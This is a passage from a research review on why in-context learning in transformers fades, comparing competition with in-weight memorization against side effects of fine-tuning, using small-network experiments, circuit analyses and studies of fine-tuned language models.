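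The models lost the most on the skills they had acquired last. Across the seven tests of older skills, the improvement from instruction tuning and related training correlated with the later loss at between 0.83 and 0.98 in three of the models, and at 0.56 in the fourth, Qwen3-8B. That model even improved on BBH, from 47.4% to 53.9%, closer to the 56.5% its original pretrained version scored. Acquiring a skill early doesn't always protect it, though. ICL appears during pretraining, yet zero-context training weakened it in the translation experiments, where the two Llama models had only been pretrained.

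### When in-context learning prevents memorization

Researchers can test this more directly by teaching a small network ICL and then continuing to train it on a single fixed task. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) did this in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* to model how people learn. Their main task placed 25 colored animals on a five-by-five grid. In the simple version, the color gave one coordinate and the animal gave the other. The prompt showed the positions of nine animals, and the network had to work out the other 16.

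The researchers first trained a transformer on 12,000 such grids, each with a different arrangement, so that it learned to work out the rule from the prompt. They then trained it on one new grid, keeping the nine examples in the prompt and giving feedback only on those nine. This is close to fine-tuning on fixed-label data with useful context.

How much the network memorized depended on whether ICL worked. *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the figures. When the prompt listed the examples in order, one full row and then one full column or the reverse, the network placed all the unseen animals correctly before any further training. It made almost no errors on the new grid, so its weights hardly changed and it memorized little. When the researchers rotated the grid so that color and animal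 each affected both coordinates, the network placed fewer than 1% of the unseen animals correctly. It then made large errors during training, so its weights changed a lot and it memorized the nine examples.

When the prompt was orderly, the network kept generalizing to unseen animals whether its training queries came in groups or shuffled. In-context learning worked poorly when the prompt itself was shuffled, and the network relied more on its weights.

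Russin and colleagues also weakened ICL directly by randomly blocking attention to some of the examples during training on the new grid. The more they blocked, the more errors the network made while learning, and the better it retained the answers when later tested without examples in the prompt.

ICL and IWL do trade off here, but in the opposite direction from the one the competition view requires. Successful ICL prevented memorization by leaving few errors to correct. The experiment doesn't show that memorization weakened ICL, because the researchers caused the weakness by blocking attention. Their main experiments also don't test the network on new grids after it has memorized one, so they don't show whether it lost the general ability.

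The protection may be temporary, since the character-labelling network kept memorizing after it could solve its task with ICL. The grid experiments stopped after relatively little training on each new task, so they can't rule out the same slow memorization. They do show that useful context, which zero-shot fine-tuning lacks, can delay memorization.

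## Which parts of the network change when in-context learning fades

Two networks that lose in-context learning (ICL) on similar data can still change differently inside. Researchers know most about the internal change in small networks, because Singh and colleagues (2025) traced it in a transformer simple enough to analyze part by part. There is much less evidence from fine-tuned language models, and most of it comes from studies with other aims.

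### What replaces in-context learning

The transformer had two attention-only layers with eight heads each. The researchers trained it on the enlarged Omniglot set of 12,800 classes, each with 20 images and a fixed label. Every training sequence was bursty, with two labelled images and a query, so the model could label the query either by ICL or by recalling a memorized label.

Four tests distinguished these strategies. Suppose the characters X, Y and Z have the labels 24, 25 and 26 in training, and the query is another image of X. The table shows how a network would answer if it used only ICL or only context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), which picks the label in the prompt that the weights associate with the query.

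| Prompt | Labelled images | Answer from ICL | Answer from CIWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 24, Y 25 | 24 | 24 |
| New-task test | X 0, Y 1 | 0 | Guess |
| Conflict test | X 25, Y 24 | 25 | 24 |
| CIWL test | Y 24, Z 26 | Guess | 24 |
| In-weights test | Y 25, Z 26 | Guess | Guess |

Only pure in-weights learning (IWL) gives 24 on the last test, because the correct label is missing from the prompt.

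ICL appeared early and then faded, as in the larger networks. The network barely learned to produce labels from memory alone, which most earlier work had treated as the alternative to ICL. Even in a run 16 times as long, it gave the right label on the in-weights test only 0.08% of the time, about ten times the chance rate but still negligible. On the CIWL test, where guessing between the two labels gives 50%, it reached 98.7%. The network had learned to recognize each character's label among two candidates but could rarely produce it unaided. This is probably because the right label was in the prompt throughout training, so the network never had to choose from all 12,800 labels.

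### A reused second layer and a changed first layer

Both strategies use nearly the same second layer. In the training prompt "X 24 Y 25 X", X and Y are images, the numbers are their labels, and the last X is the query. In the ICL phase, the two layers form the standard induction circuit. At label 24, a first-layer head attends to the previous position and stores information about the image X. A second-layer head can then match label 24's position to the query and copy the label.

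In the CIWL phase, the first-layer head at label 24 attends mostly to its own position instead. Singh and colleagues believe that it now converts the label into something like a typical image of X, although they could not verify this directly. The second-layer head can still look for a label position that resembles the query and copy the label. On a conflict test with X as the query, it therefore attends to label 24 and copies it, even though that label now comes after the image of Y.

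The second layer's attention fits this account. On the CIWL test, its heads attended mainly to the correct label, whichever image came before it. When the researchers increased or decreased a single head's attention to that label, the network's answers tracked the change almost perfectly.

They also removed the first layer's contributions one at a time. Removing its direct effect on the output lowered accuracy on the CIWL test only from 98.7% to 98.5%. Removing its effect on the second layer's keys, which determine where the heads attend, lowered accuracy to 57.5%. Removing its effect on the values, which the heads copy, lowered accuracy to 59.3%, and removing its effect on the queries lowered it to 95.4%. The first layer therefore matters mainly because it changes the information stored at the label positions. CIWL doesn't require two layers, since a one-layer network can learn it just as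 well. The network's reliance on the first layer makes more sense if CIWL shares parts with ICL.

The most direct evidence comes from swapping weights between checkpoints of the same run. The researchers combined the network's final second layer and output weights with the first layer from an earlier checkpoint. This hybrid behaved almost exactly as the original network had at that checkpoint, except early in training, before either strategy had formed. With first layers from successive checkpoints, ICL rose and then fell as it had in the original run, even though the second layer came from a network that had already lost it. When they instead fixed the first layer at one checkpoint and let the second layer keep changing, the network's behavior hardly changed after that point.

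These swaps moved the input embeddings together with the first layer, so they don't isolate the attention heads. A separate test isolated them by disabling the three first-layer heads that did most of the attending to the previous position. Disabling these heads near the peak of ICL reduced accuracy on the new-task test to chance. But the roles were not tied to particular heads. When the researchers retrained the network from the same starting point with those three heads disabled throughout, ICL still appeared, though a little later, and faded more slowly.

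In another run, they prevented every first-layer head from attending to the previous position. ICL never appeared, but CIWL developed much as usual, so CIWL doesn't need ICL to develop first. The result also suggests that the competition between them is lopsided, since ICL gives way to CIWL but does little to slow it.

### Switching the training data

ICL, by contrast, seems to benefit from CIWL. When Singh and colleagues reassigned the labels at random in every sequence, so that only ICL could work, a new network did no better than chance between the two labels for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer and output weights from the end of the standard run and held them fixed. ICL had already faded by the end of that run, so half of the circuit still worked after the fading.

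To check that the second layer wasn't just left over from earlier ICL, the researchers trained another network only on prompts like those in the CIWL test, where ICL is useless, and saved its weights at many points. Second layers saved after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences also allowed a new network to learn ICL. Earlier and later ones did not, presumably because the layer was at first too undeveloped and later too specialized.

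They then took whole networks from this run and continued training them on the standard bursty data, which both strategies can solve. Networks from early checkpoints acquired ICL for a while before CIWL took over, but those from late checkpoints never acquired ICL. Once CIWL labels nearly every sequence correctly, little error remains for ICL to reduce. In the grid experiments of Russin and colleagues, the reverse happened, and working ICL left little error for memorization in the weights to reduce.

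The networks started without ICL and were then trained on data that rewarded it, whereas ordinary fine-tuning takes a language model that already has ICL and trains it on data that may not reward it. The late checkpoints therefore show that a finished CIWL solution can prevent ICL from forming, but not that ICL lost in fine-tuning can't be recovered. A closer test would continue training the two-layer network from near its ICL peak on sequences that ICL can't solve, but Singh and colleagues did not include that experiment.

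### A loss with shared and competing parts

To show how two strategies could both help and displace each other, Singh and colleagues wrote down a small model with four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d. The list a stands for the first-layer part of ICL and d for the first-layer part of CIWL, while b and c stand for the parts they share. Training adjusts all four to reduce the loss

(‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

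The asterisks mark the correct values, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the next. The bracket contains the error of ICL plus a constant, μ, and the factor after it is the error of CIWL. Each error reaches zero only if all three of its parts are correct. This idea comes from *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024), which found that three subcircuits have to develop before an induction head can form.

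Because the model multiplies the two errors, either strategy can reduce the loss. The constant μ determines which one ends with the lower loss. Suppose each error is 1 when its strategy is absent and 0 when it is complete. With μ at 0.1, the value used in the simulations, ICL alone leaves a loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and CIWL alone leaves 1.1 × 0 = 0. The last term, with α also set to 0.1, represents the competition for the first layer by penalizing the network for having both a and d.

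The lengths of the lists determine the timing. In the simulations, *a*, *b* and *c* had 20 entries each and *d* had 160, which made *d* slower to learn, so ICL was complete first. As *d* slowly improved, the penalty pushed *a* back to zero and ICL faded. CIWL also worsened briefly in the simulation just as ICL was nearly complete, which the researchers had not looked for. When they went back to the real transformer's loss curves, they found a similar worsening.

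The researchers assumed that CIWL is slower but better in the end, so their model can't explain either property. It does predict that if μ is zero, the faster strategy will become dominant and remain so, because both strategies can reach zero loss.

In the real network, CIWL's advantage most likely came from imprecise matching between different drawings of a character. Singh and colleagues therefore made the matching image identical to the query, and ICL persisted. They kept 20 images per class, so CIWL was as useful as before, yet the network came to follow the prompt on essentially every conflict test. In a 12-layer network like the one in the 2023 study, ICL also showed no sign of declining with identical images, although it had only partly faded by the end of the comparison run without them.

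This result supports the view that the network ends up using the strategy with the lower eventual loss, but it doesn't distinguish this model from the gated model of Chan and colleagues, which also predicts that ICL lasts longer when matching is more precise.

### Fine-tuning without labels to choose from

CIWL needs candidate labels in the prompt. Zero-shot prompts usually have none, so zero-shot fine-tuning can't train a network to choose among them. If a memorized solution displaces ICL during this fine-tuning, it must be pure IWL, which the two-layer network barely learned. Gemini Nano 1 used IWL when it answered with memorized cities that weren't in the prompt.

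Some zero-shot prompts list possible answers, such as the multiple-choice questions that Lee and colleagues used to fine-tune Qwen2.5 and prompts that ask for "True" or "False". A model could learn to use its weights to pick among the listed options, much as in CIWL. But these prompts have no labelled examples for first-layer heads to process, so training wouldn't directly reward those heads for shifting their attention from the previous position to their own.

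Networks may also differ in where they store memorized answers. The two-layer transformer had no MLP layers, so it had to store nearly all its associations in attention. When Singh and colleagues added MLP layers, the main results looked similar, but pure IWL became much stronger in a version with few classes and few images per class. The earlier results with selective weight decay also suggest that MLP layers take part in memorization when they are available. With MLP layers and only five images per class, ICL in the two-layer network came back after fading. The change in the first layer may therefore be only one of several ways ICL can fade.

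When in-context learning (ICL) fades in the two-layer transformer, the model still compares the query with the examples, but it uses information derived from each label instead of from the image before it. Restoring the old first layer brings ICL back at once. Lee and colleagues derived a different change for linear attention, in which fine-tuning sets the query-key block to zero and the model stops comparing examples with the query. Restoring ICL in that model would require restoring the comparison itself.

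### Measurements inside fine-tuned language models

Existing studies each cover part of the question, but none appears to have tracked both previous-token heads and induction heads through fine-tuning while also testing whether ICL got worse. We therefore don't know whether a language model goes through the change seen in the two-layer network.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, come closest to counting the relevant heads. They fine-tuned all the weights of four models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, question answering or translation. They then showed each model a random sequence of 50 tokens twice in a row. In the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the current token in the first copy. Llama-2-7B still had 49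 to 61 such heads after fine-tuning on five of the six datasets, and 15 after fine-tuning on the sixth. The cut-off for counting a head depends partly on how the scores are distributed, so the count of 15 may exaggerate the difference.

A head normally needs information from a previous-token head to pass this test. The surviving induction heads are therefore evidence that the whole circuit still worked on repeated tokens, and that fine-tuning had not made every earlier head attend from each token to itself. But Li and colleagues give no counts for the models before fine-tuning and did not test ICL, so the circuit might have weakened, or ICL might not have declined at all.

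They also found that the layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones that mattered most for the task, so a large change in attention is a poor guide to why an ability was lost. They tested the cause more directly by freezing the components that two tasks both relied on and fine-tuning the rest of the model on one task. In all nine combinations of model and tasks, the model did better on the other task than after ordinary fine-tuning, with relative gains of 2% to 84%. This fits the side-effect view, since changes to shared components caused some of the damage, but the experiment measured performance on whole tasks rather than the model's use of examples.

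He and Hu tested in-context learning and found that Llama-2-7B benefited less from correct labels after ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights. But their measure of how differently the model attends to correctly and incorrectly labelled examples fell only from 0.516 to 0.500. In an earlier run with a higher learning rate and different data, it dropped to about 0.20, so the size of the change depends heavily on how the fine-tuning is done.

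The two-layer network shows why this measure is hard to interpret. In its ICL phase, the second-layer heads attend to the label after the matching image, so swapping the labels doesn't move their attention. In the CIWL phase, their attention follows the memorized label to its new position. If ICL faded this way, attention would become more sensitive to swapped labels. The nearly constant value in Llama-2-7B is weak evidence against such a switch, at least in the middle layers that He and Hu measured.

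Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, taught Llama-3-8B to sort pairs of whole numbers into two classes, "Baz" and "Rud", either by putting labelled examples in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model on them. With 200 examples per class, the two methods were similarly accurate on new pairs. But from the middle layers on, the fine-tuned model represented all the pairs in a class in nearly the same way, and the two classes in opposite directions. With examples in the prompt, the representations stayed much more varied. This collapse was milder when the researchers fine-tuned with LoRA instead of updating all the weights.

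This somewhat resembles the small networks of Chen and colleagues, which grouped queries by character when they were good at IWL. In both cases, learning in the weights organized the representations around what the network had been trained to distinguish. A model that had collapsed its inputs into two groups might find it harder to learn a different grouping from a prompt. Confavreux and colleagues did not test this, since they compared two ways of learning one task rather than ICL before and after fine-tuning.

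The best evidence about ICL loss concerns function vector heads, the attention heads that matter most for few-shot accuracy in large models. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four chat models on sequences of tasks, using prompts with an instruction and a single input. They tested the models on four other tasks, with no examples and with five. In all 12 combinations of model and task sequence, the five-example scores fell more. After fine-tuning on five classification tasks, Llama-2-7B's average fell from 42.2 to 37.7 without examples, and from 46.6 to 27.0 with five.

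For each task, Jiang and colleagues computed a function vector by summing the average outputs of the ten attention heads with the largest effect on few-shot answers. During fine-tuning, the vectors for the test tasks drifted from their original values, and performance tended to fall as they moved away and recover as they moved back. Adding the original vector back during a test raised scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, by an average of 7.3 points in one task sequence. Subtracting the vector of the most recently trained task also helped, in one case raising the score from 39.5 to 49.1. The researchers chose the best of five layers for each intervention, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would with a layer fixed in advance.

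They conclude that the model still has the functions for the old tasks, but that new ones have "overshadowed" them. This is closer to format specialization than to competition, because a habit learned in fine-tuning carried over to prompts that called for something else. The dominant signal is for the wrong task, whereas CIWL gave the two-layer network correct answers on the prompts it was trained on.

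Results from a modified form of fine-tuning support this reading. Jiang and colleagues penalized changes in the outputs of the ten heads, and added a second penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those of its earlier version with the function vector added. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B this way on the same classification tasks, its average five-example score over a wider set of six test tasks was 53.2, compared with 27.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 54.4 before any fine-tuning. Because they used both penalties together, the improvement may not come entirely from stabilizing the heads.

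The old functions might also have survived for a simpler reason. The fine-tuning applied LoRA only to the query and value weights, so it could not overwrite anything the models had stored in the MLP layers.

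## Whether small-model results carry over to pretrained language models

Most of what researchers know about the transience of in-context learning (ICL) comes from networks that represent each position with 64 numbers and learn a single labelling task from random starting weights. Before fine-tuning, a language model usually represents each position with thousands of numbers, can already learn from its prompt, and has trained on text about a wide range of subjects. Some of these differences make memorized answers more likely to displace ICL during fine-tuning, and others make this less likely.

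### How often each item comes up

In the two-layer network of Singh and colleagues, the shift to context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) began at around 3 million training sequences, and CIWL had taken over after about 20 million. There were 12,800 classes with 20 images each, so each class had been the query roughly 230 times when the shift began. By 20 million sequences, each class had been the query about 1,600 times and each image about 80 times.

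Larger networks take much longer to lose in-context learning (ICL). In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer transformers on fixed-label Omniglot data for 40 million steps. Each of the 1,613 classes was the query about 790,000 times. ICL rose early and then declined only gradually.

Fine-tuning usually makes a few passes over its data, so the model might see each item three times. If the count from the two-layer network applied directly, the model would need to see each item hundreds of times as often before memorized answers displaced ICL.

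The small-model results probably don't carry over directly to pretrained language models. The small network memorizes slowly partly because ICL already answers most of its training sequences, which leaves little error to learn from. In zero-shot fine-tuning, the prompt contains no examples, so ICL doesn't reduce what the model learns from each repetition. The small network also has to fit 12,800 associations into a few attention heads, where Singh and colleagues suspect that they overlap. A language model has far more capacity and already represents different names and cities differently, so it only has to connect them. For example, the models that Padmanabhan and colleagues trained on invented news learned many new facts from a single pass over each article.

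Counting repetitions per item can also mislead when all the items belong to one task. Three passes over 1,000 multiple-choice questions give a model only three attempts at each question but 3,000 rounds of practice at the task. A general method stored in the weights could therefore start to replace ICL long before the model memorizes any particular answer.

The number of items matters too. ICL faded more slowly in small networks trained on more classes. Fine-tuning sets range from the eight pairs in the Gemini Nano experiment to many thousands of examples. If competition occurs in language models, it should be easiest to find when a model is fine-tuned for many passes on a small set of fixed answers.

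### Width and learning speed

The largest language models that Kapl and colleagues trained are 2,048 numbers wide, 32 times the width of the small networks. Wider networks lost ICL more slowly, so if the two abilities compete for space, that competition is less likely in language models. But Nguyen and Reddy argue that in their setting the outcome depends on how quickly the network learns each ability, not on how much it can store.

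Nguyen and Reddy's network was given 100 labelled items and then had to label a copy of one of them. The items came from a fixed set of K, each with a permanent label. When K was well below 10,000, the network memorized the labels and never acquired ICL. When K was well above 10,000, it acquired ICL and did not memorize. The memorizing part of the network, an MLP, had the capacity for sets larger than 10,000. When trained on its own, it could memorize up to 50,000 items, but the time it needed grew as K^0.7.

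In their simplified model, ICL depends on w, the strength of the attention output, and on β, which sets how sharply attention picks out the matching item. Early in training they grow at the rates

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N)·w·e^β

where N is the number of items in the context, c₁ is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1. Both rates start out low because N is large. As the MLP memorizes, c₁ shrinks and ICL develops even more slowly. If the MLP finishes first, there is no error left to correct and ICL never forms.

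ICL takes time proportional to the context length N to form, so a longer context should raise the number of items needed for the model to acquire it. The theory predicts that this threshold grows as N^1.43, and the experiments gave an exponent of 1.41. This is good evidence that the threshold depends on learning speed rather than capacity, because a longer context doesn't give the MLP more labels to store. Near the threshold, about 250 runs that differed only in their random starting point either acquired ICL fairly early or never did.

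Under the same theory, a set with 100 times as many items takes about 25 times as long to memorize, so each item needs only a quarter as many repetitions. The number of repetitions needed, including the 1,600 queries per class in the two-layer network, therefore depends on the size of the set.

A network's design, as well as its size, affects how much ICL it keeps. Kapl and colleagues compared three networks of equal final depth: an ordinary 12-layer network, one that grew from four layers to 12 by copying its own layers, and one that applied the same four layers three times. The grown and looped networks kept more ICL than the ordinary one and were worse at recalling labels from their weights.

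### When in-context learning comes first

A pretrained language model already has in-context learning (ICL) when fine-tuning starts. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, this multiplies the rate of memorization by e^(−w) on prompts that ICL can solve, so with w = 5 memorization would be about 150 times slower. Fine-tuning on prompts with useful examples should therefore preserve ICL for a long time, which fits the grid experiments of Russin and colleagues.

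Zero-shot prompts remove this protection because they contain no matching item for attention to retrieve, so the MLP memorizes at full speed. But the zero-shot loss doesn't lower w either, so the ability to learn in context should survive.

Fine-tuning could change the balance between the stored label and the label in the prompt, because the model adds the outputs of attention and the MLP. Suppose that after fine-tuning the MLP contributes 6 units of log-odds toward its stored label, while attention contributes 5 toward a different label in the prompt. The stored label leads by 1 unit, so its probability is about 73%. For an unfamiliar item, the MLP contributes nothing toward either label, and the model follows the prompt with a probability above 99%. Such a model would fail a conflict test on the items it had memorized but still pass a new-task test.

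This result depends on keeping the two parts separate. In the two-layer network of Singh and colleagues, ICL and CIWL shared a layer. Nguyen and Reddy caution that larger models may contain many interacting circuits. But competition can occur without the particular circuit found in that network. Wurgaft and colleagues saw transience in a one-layer transformer that never formed induction heads.

### Variety, sudden changes and weight decay

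ICL no longer helps the character-labelling network once it has memorized the labels, but pretraining text keeps introducing unfamiliar names and rare words. In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, if item frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1 or less, most of the remaining error comes from rare items that the network hasn't memorized, so ICL stays useful. This makes transience less likely during pretraining, but does little to protect ICL in a model that is then fine-tuned on a narrow dataset without those rare items.

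Fine-tuning also changes the data abruptly, whereas transience occurs on data that reward both solutions throughout. Kapl and colleagues grew language models by copying layers during early pretraining. This disrupted the models' induction heads, which recovered quickly as pretraining continued. A network can recover from a sudden disturbance in this way when training still rewards the disrupted ability, but zero-shot fine-tuning would not reward this recovery. The abrupt change therefore makes a loss of ICL more likely, but for the reason given by the side-effect view.

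Changing the fine-tuning data can also make a model rely more on its prompt. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), fine-tuning with more context lowered accuracy when no context was given in four of five pretrained models. In all five, it widened the gap between accuracy with supporting context and accuracy with conflicting context. Like small networks, language models can thus come to rely more on the prompt and less on stored answers, or the reverse, and the fine-tuning data affect which happens.

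Regularization is harder to compare. ICL faded in Kapl and colleagues' Omniglot runs without any weight decay, whereas in Nguyen and Reddy's model it fades only with a penalty on attention. To see ICL fade in a run of manageable length, Nguyen and Reddy made the penalty on the attention parameters w and β ten million times as strong as the one on the rest of the network. Language-model training normally applies about the same weight decay to attention and MLP weights.

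The decay is also slow. Kapl and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter models with a weight decay of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.0002. With those settings, decay alone would shrink a weight by about half over the 42,400 steps of pretraining. In 2,000 steps of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00003, the same weight decay would shrink it by less than 1%. Weight decay alone therefore can't explain a collapse within a few hundred steps, such as the format specialization that Wang and colleagues saw.

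### Random tokens in ordinary pretraining

Something like transience occurs in models trained on natural text. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could work out a token's role from context alone. They replaced the token's embedding with random numbers, so that it carried no information of its own. The task is similar to recognizing that "gluck" is a noun in "the gluck is wug".

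The first experiment used the MultiBERTs, language models trained on books and Wikipedia from different random starting points. A simple classifier learned to tell nouns from adjectives using the models' internal representations, and was then tested on sentences like "The dog is happy" with random embeddings in place of "dog" and "happy". Its accuracy on these sentences rose early in the models' pretraining but fell to chance by the end.

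With real words, the models used context for much longer. They increasingly relied on the words themselves, so later versions were more likely to treat "happy" in "The happy is dog" as an adjective despite its position. The benefit of context faded sooner for common words than for rare ones. Similarly, the small networks memorized common classes first.

The second test used Pythia-1.4B, which has public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. The prompt had the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", and Anand and colleagues compared the probability of the right answer, Z, with that of Y. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when X, Y and Z were ordinary letters, but when X had a random embedding, it peaked early and then dropped below chance.

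A score below chance means that the model favored Y. An induction head would also predict Y, because Y came after "X are" the first time. Pythia may therefore still have been copying from the prompt, and may have lost only the ability to take the second step to Z.

Both tests use random embeddings, for which the weights can't hold a memorized answer that would compete with the prompt. By late pretraining, such an embedding may be unlike anything the model normally receives. In Anand and colleagues' small-scale experiments, trained embeddings ended up far from random ones, and ICL on random tokens disappeared just as the embeddings began to separate nouns from adjectives. Memorization thus seems to contribute to the loss of ICL by changing the kind of input later layers learn to process. L2 regularization, which had preserved ordinary ICL in the character-labelling network, did not prevent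 this loss.

Resetting all the embeddings to random values every 1,000 steps during the first part of training, and then training normally, did work. The small networks memorized common tokens and could still use unseen ones. This is a useful parallel to fine-tuning, because the networks had a robust form of ICL before they could rely on memorization, and they kept it alongside memorization. When the resetting phase was too short, ICL survived only in some cases.

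Anand and colleagues then adapted the method to fine-tune GPT-2 large. They trained it on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps, gave about 10% of the tokens random embeddings at each step, and restored the original embeddings afterwards. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with ordinary letters barely changed, from 93.3% to 92.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text left accuracy with unseen tokens well below chance. Since the training text was not made up of syllogisms, GPT-2 probably already had most of the mechanisms it needed and had to learn to apply them to unfamiliar embeddings.

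### Stronger habits or weaker in-context learning

The Pythia checkpoints also let researchers look for transience over a whole pretraining run. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) tested eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. It used 12 tasks already known to be difficult for larger models. On five of them, accuracy tended to fall during training, and it fell more in larger models.

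Memo Trap is the task closest to a conflict test. A model is given the opening "Absence makes the heart grow" and told to end the quotation with "heavy". A model that answers "fonder" is following a memorized phrase instead of the instruction. All the models trained on the same text, so the steeper decline in larger ones suggests that they form stronger habits from the same number of repetitions. This is evidence for competition in large models, despite their greater width.

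But two of the other declines could come from models getting better at picking up patterns from their prompts. In Pattern Match Suppression, the model has to give a sequence such as A, B, A, B, A an unexpected ending, so continuing the pattern is wrong. In Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. In the prompt's examples, every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so a model can wrongly learn to judge by the outcome. The remaining two tasks are versions of a test of common misconceptions, which reveals little about ICL.

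*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) measured ICL more directly in the same family of models. It tested whether the models could continue a repeated sequence of randomly chosen tokens, which they could not have memorized. This ability appeared between steps 512 and 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. At the end of training, every model with at least 410 million parameters scored between 98.6% and 99.9% on sequences of ten common tokens, though scores were lower with rare tokens.

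This doesn't contradict Anand and colleagues' finding. Niu and colleagues used real tokens in random order, so the model had learned an embedding for each one, whereas Anand and colleagues used embeddings the model had never seen.

Accuracy at translating single words from a few examples kept improving well into the later stages of training. Accuracy fluctuated on a harder task, in which the prompt said that two countries had swapped capitals and the model had to name the new capital of one of them. That task comes closest to testing whether the model follows the prompt over a memorized fact, but it also requires the model to recall the other country's capital, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied on the memorized fact instead of the prompt.

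The choice of measure can make ICL seem to fade when it doesn't. In Kapl and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter language models, the average score on 19 few-shot tasks rose during pretraining, while Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500, declined. If the loss at token 50 falls from 3.5 to 3.0 and the loss at token 500 falls from 3.0 to 2.6, the model has improved at both positions, but the difference has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.4. When the model has already learned more of what it needs to predict the text, the context has less to add, even if the model is no worse at using context.

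### Models trained for much longer

When Singh and colleagues reported transience in 2023, they warned that it might affect small language models that developers train for unusually long to make them cheap to run. Tests by Niu and colleagues offer some evidence on this because they included Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, some 50 times as many as Pythia's 300 billion. Llama beat the similarly sized Pythia-6.9B in every reported setting of the random-token tasks. For example, when the two copies of a ten-token sequence had different filler tokens in the middle, Llama scored 93.7% and Pythia 58.9%.

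The pretrained models also differ from the small networks in design and data, and testing only a final checkpoint can't show whether in-context learning was stronger earlier in training. Still, very long pretraining doesn't eliminate in-context learning. One likely reason is that pretraining uses mostly new text, whereas the small networks saw the same labelled classes up to a million times.

Niu and colleagues also tested the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. It still copied unbroken sequences almost perfectly, but it scored 73.0% on the sequences with filler, about 21 points lower than before tuning. The tuned version did slightly better than the untuned one (75.3% against 71.8%) on another task, where the model had to learn from examples which arbitrary label went with which token, and then find the token among ten distractors. Instruction tuning therefore weakened one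 use of the prompt and left others intact or improved, on tasks where the model had not learned a competing answer in training.

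## What each view predicts and how an experiment could separate them

A fall in few-shot accuracy after fine-tuning fits both views, so researchers need tests for which the views predict different results. Few papers state such predictions outright, so most of those below are inferred from the proposed mechanisms.

The competition view predicts that in-context learning (ICL) should decline as the model memorizes better, starting with the memorized items. On the side-effect view, ICL could decline before the model has memorized much, and the decline could affect tasks unlike the training task.

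| What researchers vary or measure | Competition view | Side-effect view | Can it separate the views? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | ICL falls as memorization improves | ICL can fall first | Yes, if ICL falls first | Partly, in language models |
| Conflict and new-task tests | Conflict scores fall first | New-task scores can fall as early | Yes | Not side by side after zero-shot fine-tuning |
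| More distinct items, same number of steps | Slower loss | Little change | Yes | Only from scratch |
| Unmemorizable labels, no examples | No loss | Loss possible | Yes | Only with useless examples |
| Unmemorizable labels, useful examples | ICL survives | ICL survives | No, shared | Yes |
| Memorizable labels, useful examples | ICL survives until memorized answers are better | ICL survives | Only in long runs | Short runs in language models |
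| Frozen query-key weights | Conflict scores still fall | ICL mostly survives | Yes, with a conflict test | With a conflict test only in linear attention |
| Moderate weight decay, no examples | Protects ICL by slowing memorization | Speeds up the loss | Yes | Only from scratch |
| Brief training on in-context data | Fast return | Fast return | No, shared | Yes |

### Timing and type of test

If ICL collapses before the model has memorized anything useful, memorized answers can't have displaced it. The best example so far is the format specialization that Wang and colleagues saw. A decline in ICL that occurs alongside memorization is weaker evidence for competition, because almost everything in a model changes during training. Such a decline also doesn't require two mechanisms. In Turnbull and Simon's account, a network gets worse at new tasks simply by fitting its training tasks more closely.

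*New News* (2025) describes a fall of this kind in language models fine-tuned on news items. As a model got better at answering questions about the news, it sometimes got worse at answering them when the prompt contained the news. The paper calls this the "curse of overexposure" and suggests that repeated exposure harms the circuit behind ICL. Competition fits the timing, but it is harder to see why it would cause the fall itself. The prompt and the memorized news agreed, so a model that switched from using the prompt to using its memory should have lost little accuracy, unless it switched while its memory was still less accurate than the prompt.

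An experiment should include both conflict tests and new-task tests, since the two scores can move independently. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* compared different kinds of arbitrary label for tuning Flan-PaLM-8B. The model's accuracy at following reversed labels rose from 26.5% to 33.3% when the tuning labels were whole numbers, and to 54.8% when they were words. Yet accuracy on new tasks with arbitrary labels and no instructions rose by almost the same amount, from 44.2% to 53.5% with numbers and 54.9% with words. A model can therefore score low on conflict tests because it favors familiar meanings, even if it can still learn new ones.

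If the competition view is right, the conflict score should fall first. The new-task score may fall much later, as it did in small networks trained from scratch, so a single measurement at the end of fine-tuning could miss the difference.

### Items, labels and examples

With more distinct items and the same number of training steps, the model sees each item less often and memorizes it later, so competition should take longer to erode in-context learning. But a habit such as always answering "True" or "False" should form about as quickly with 10,000 questions as with 100.

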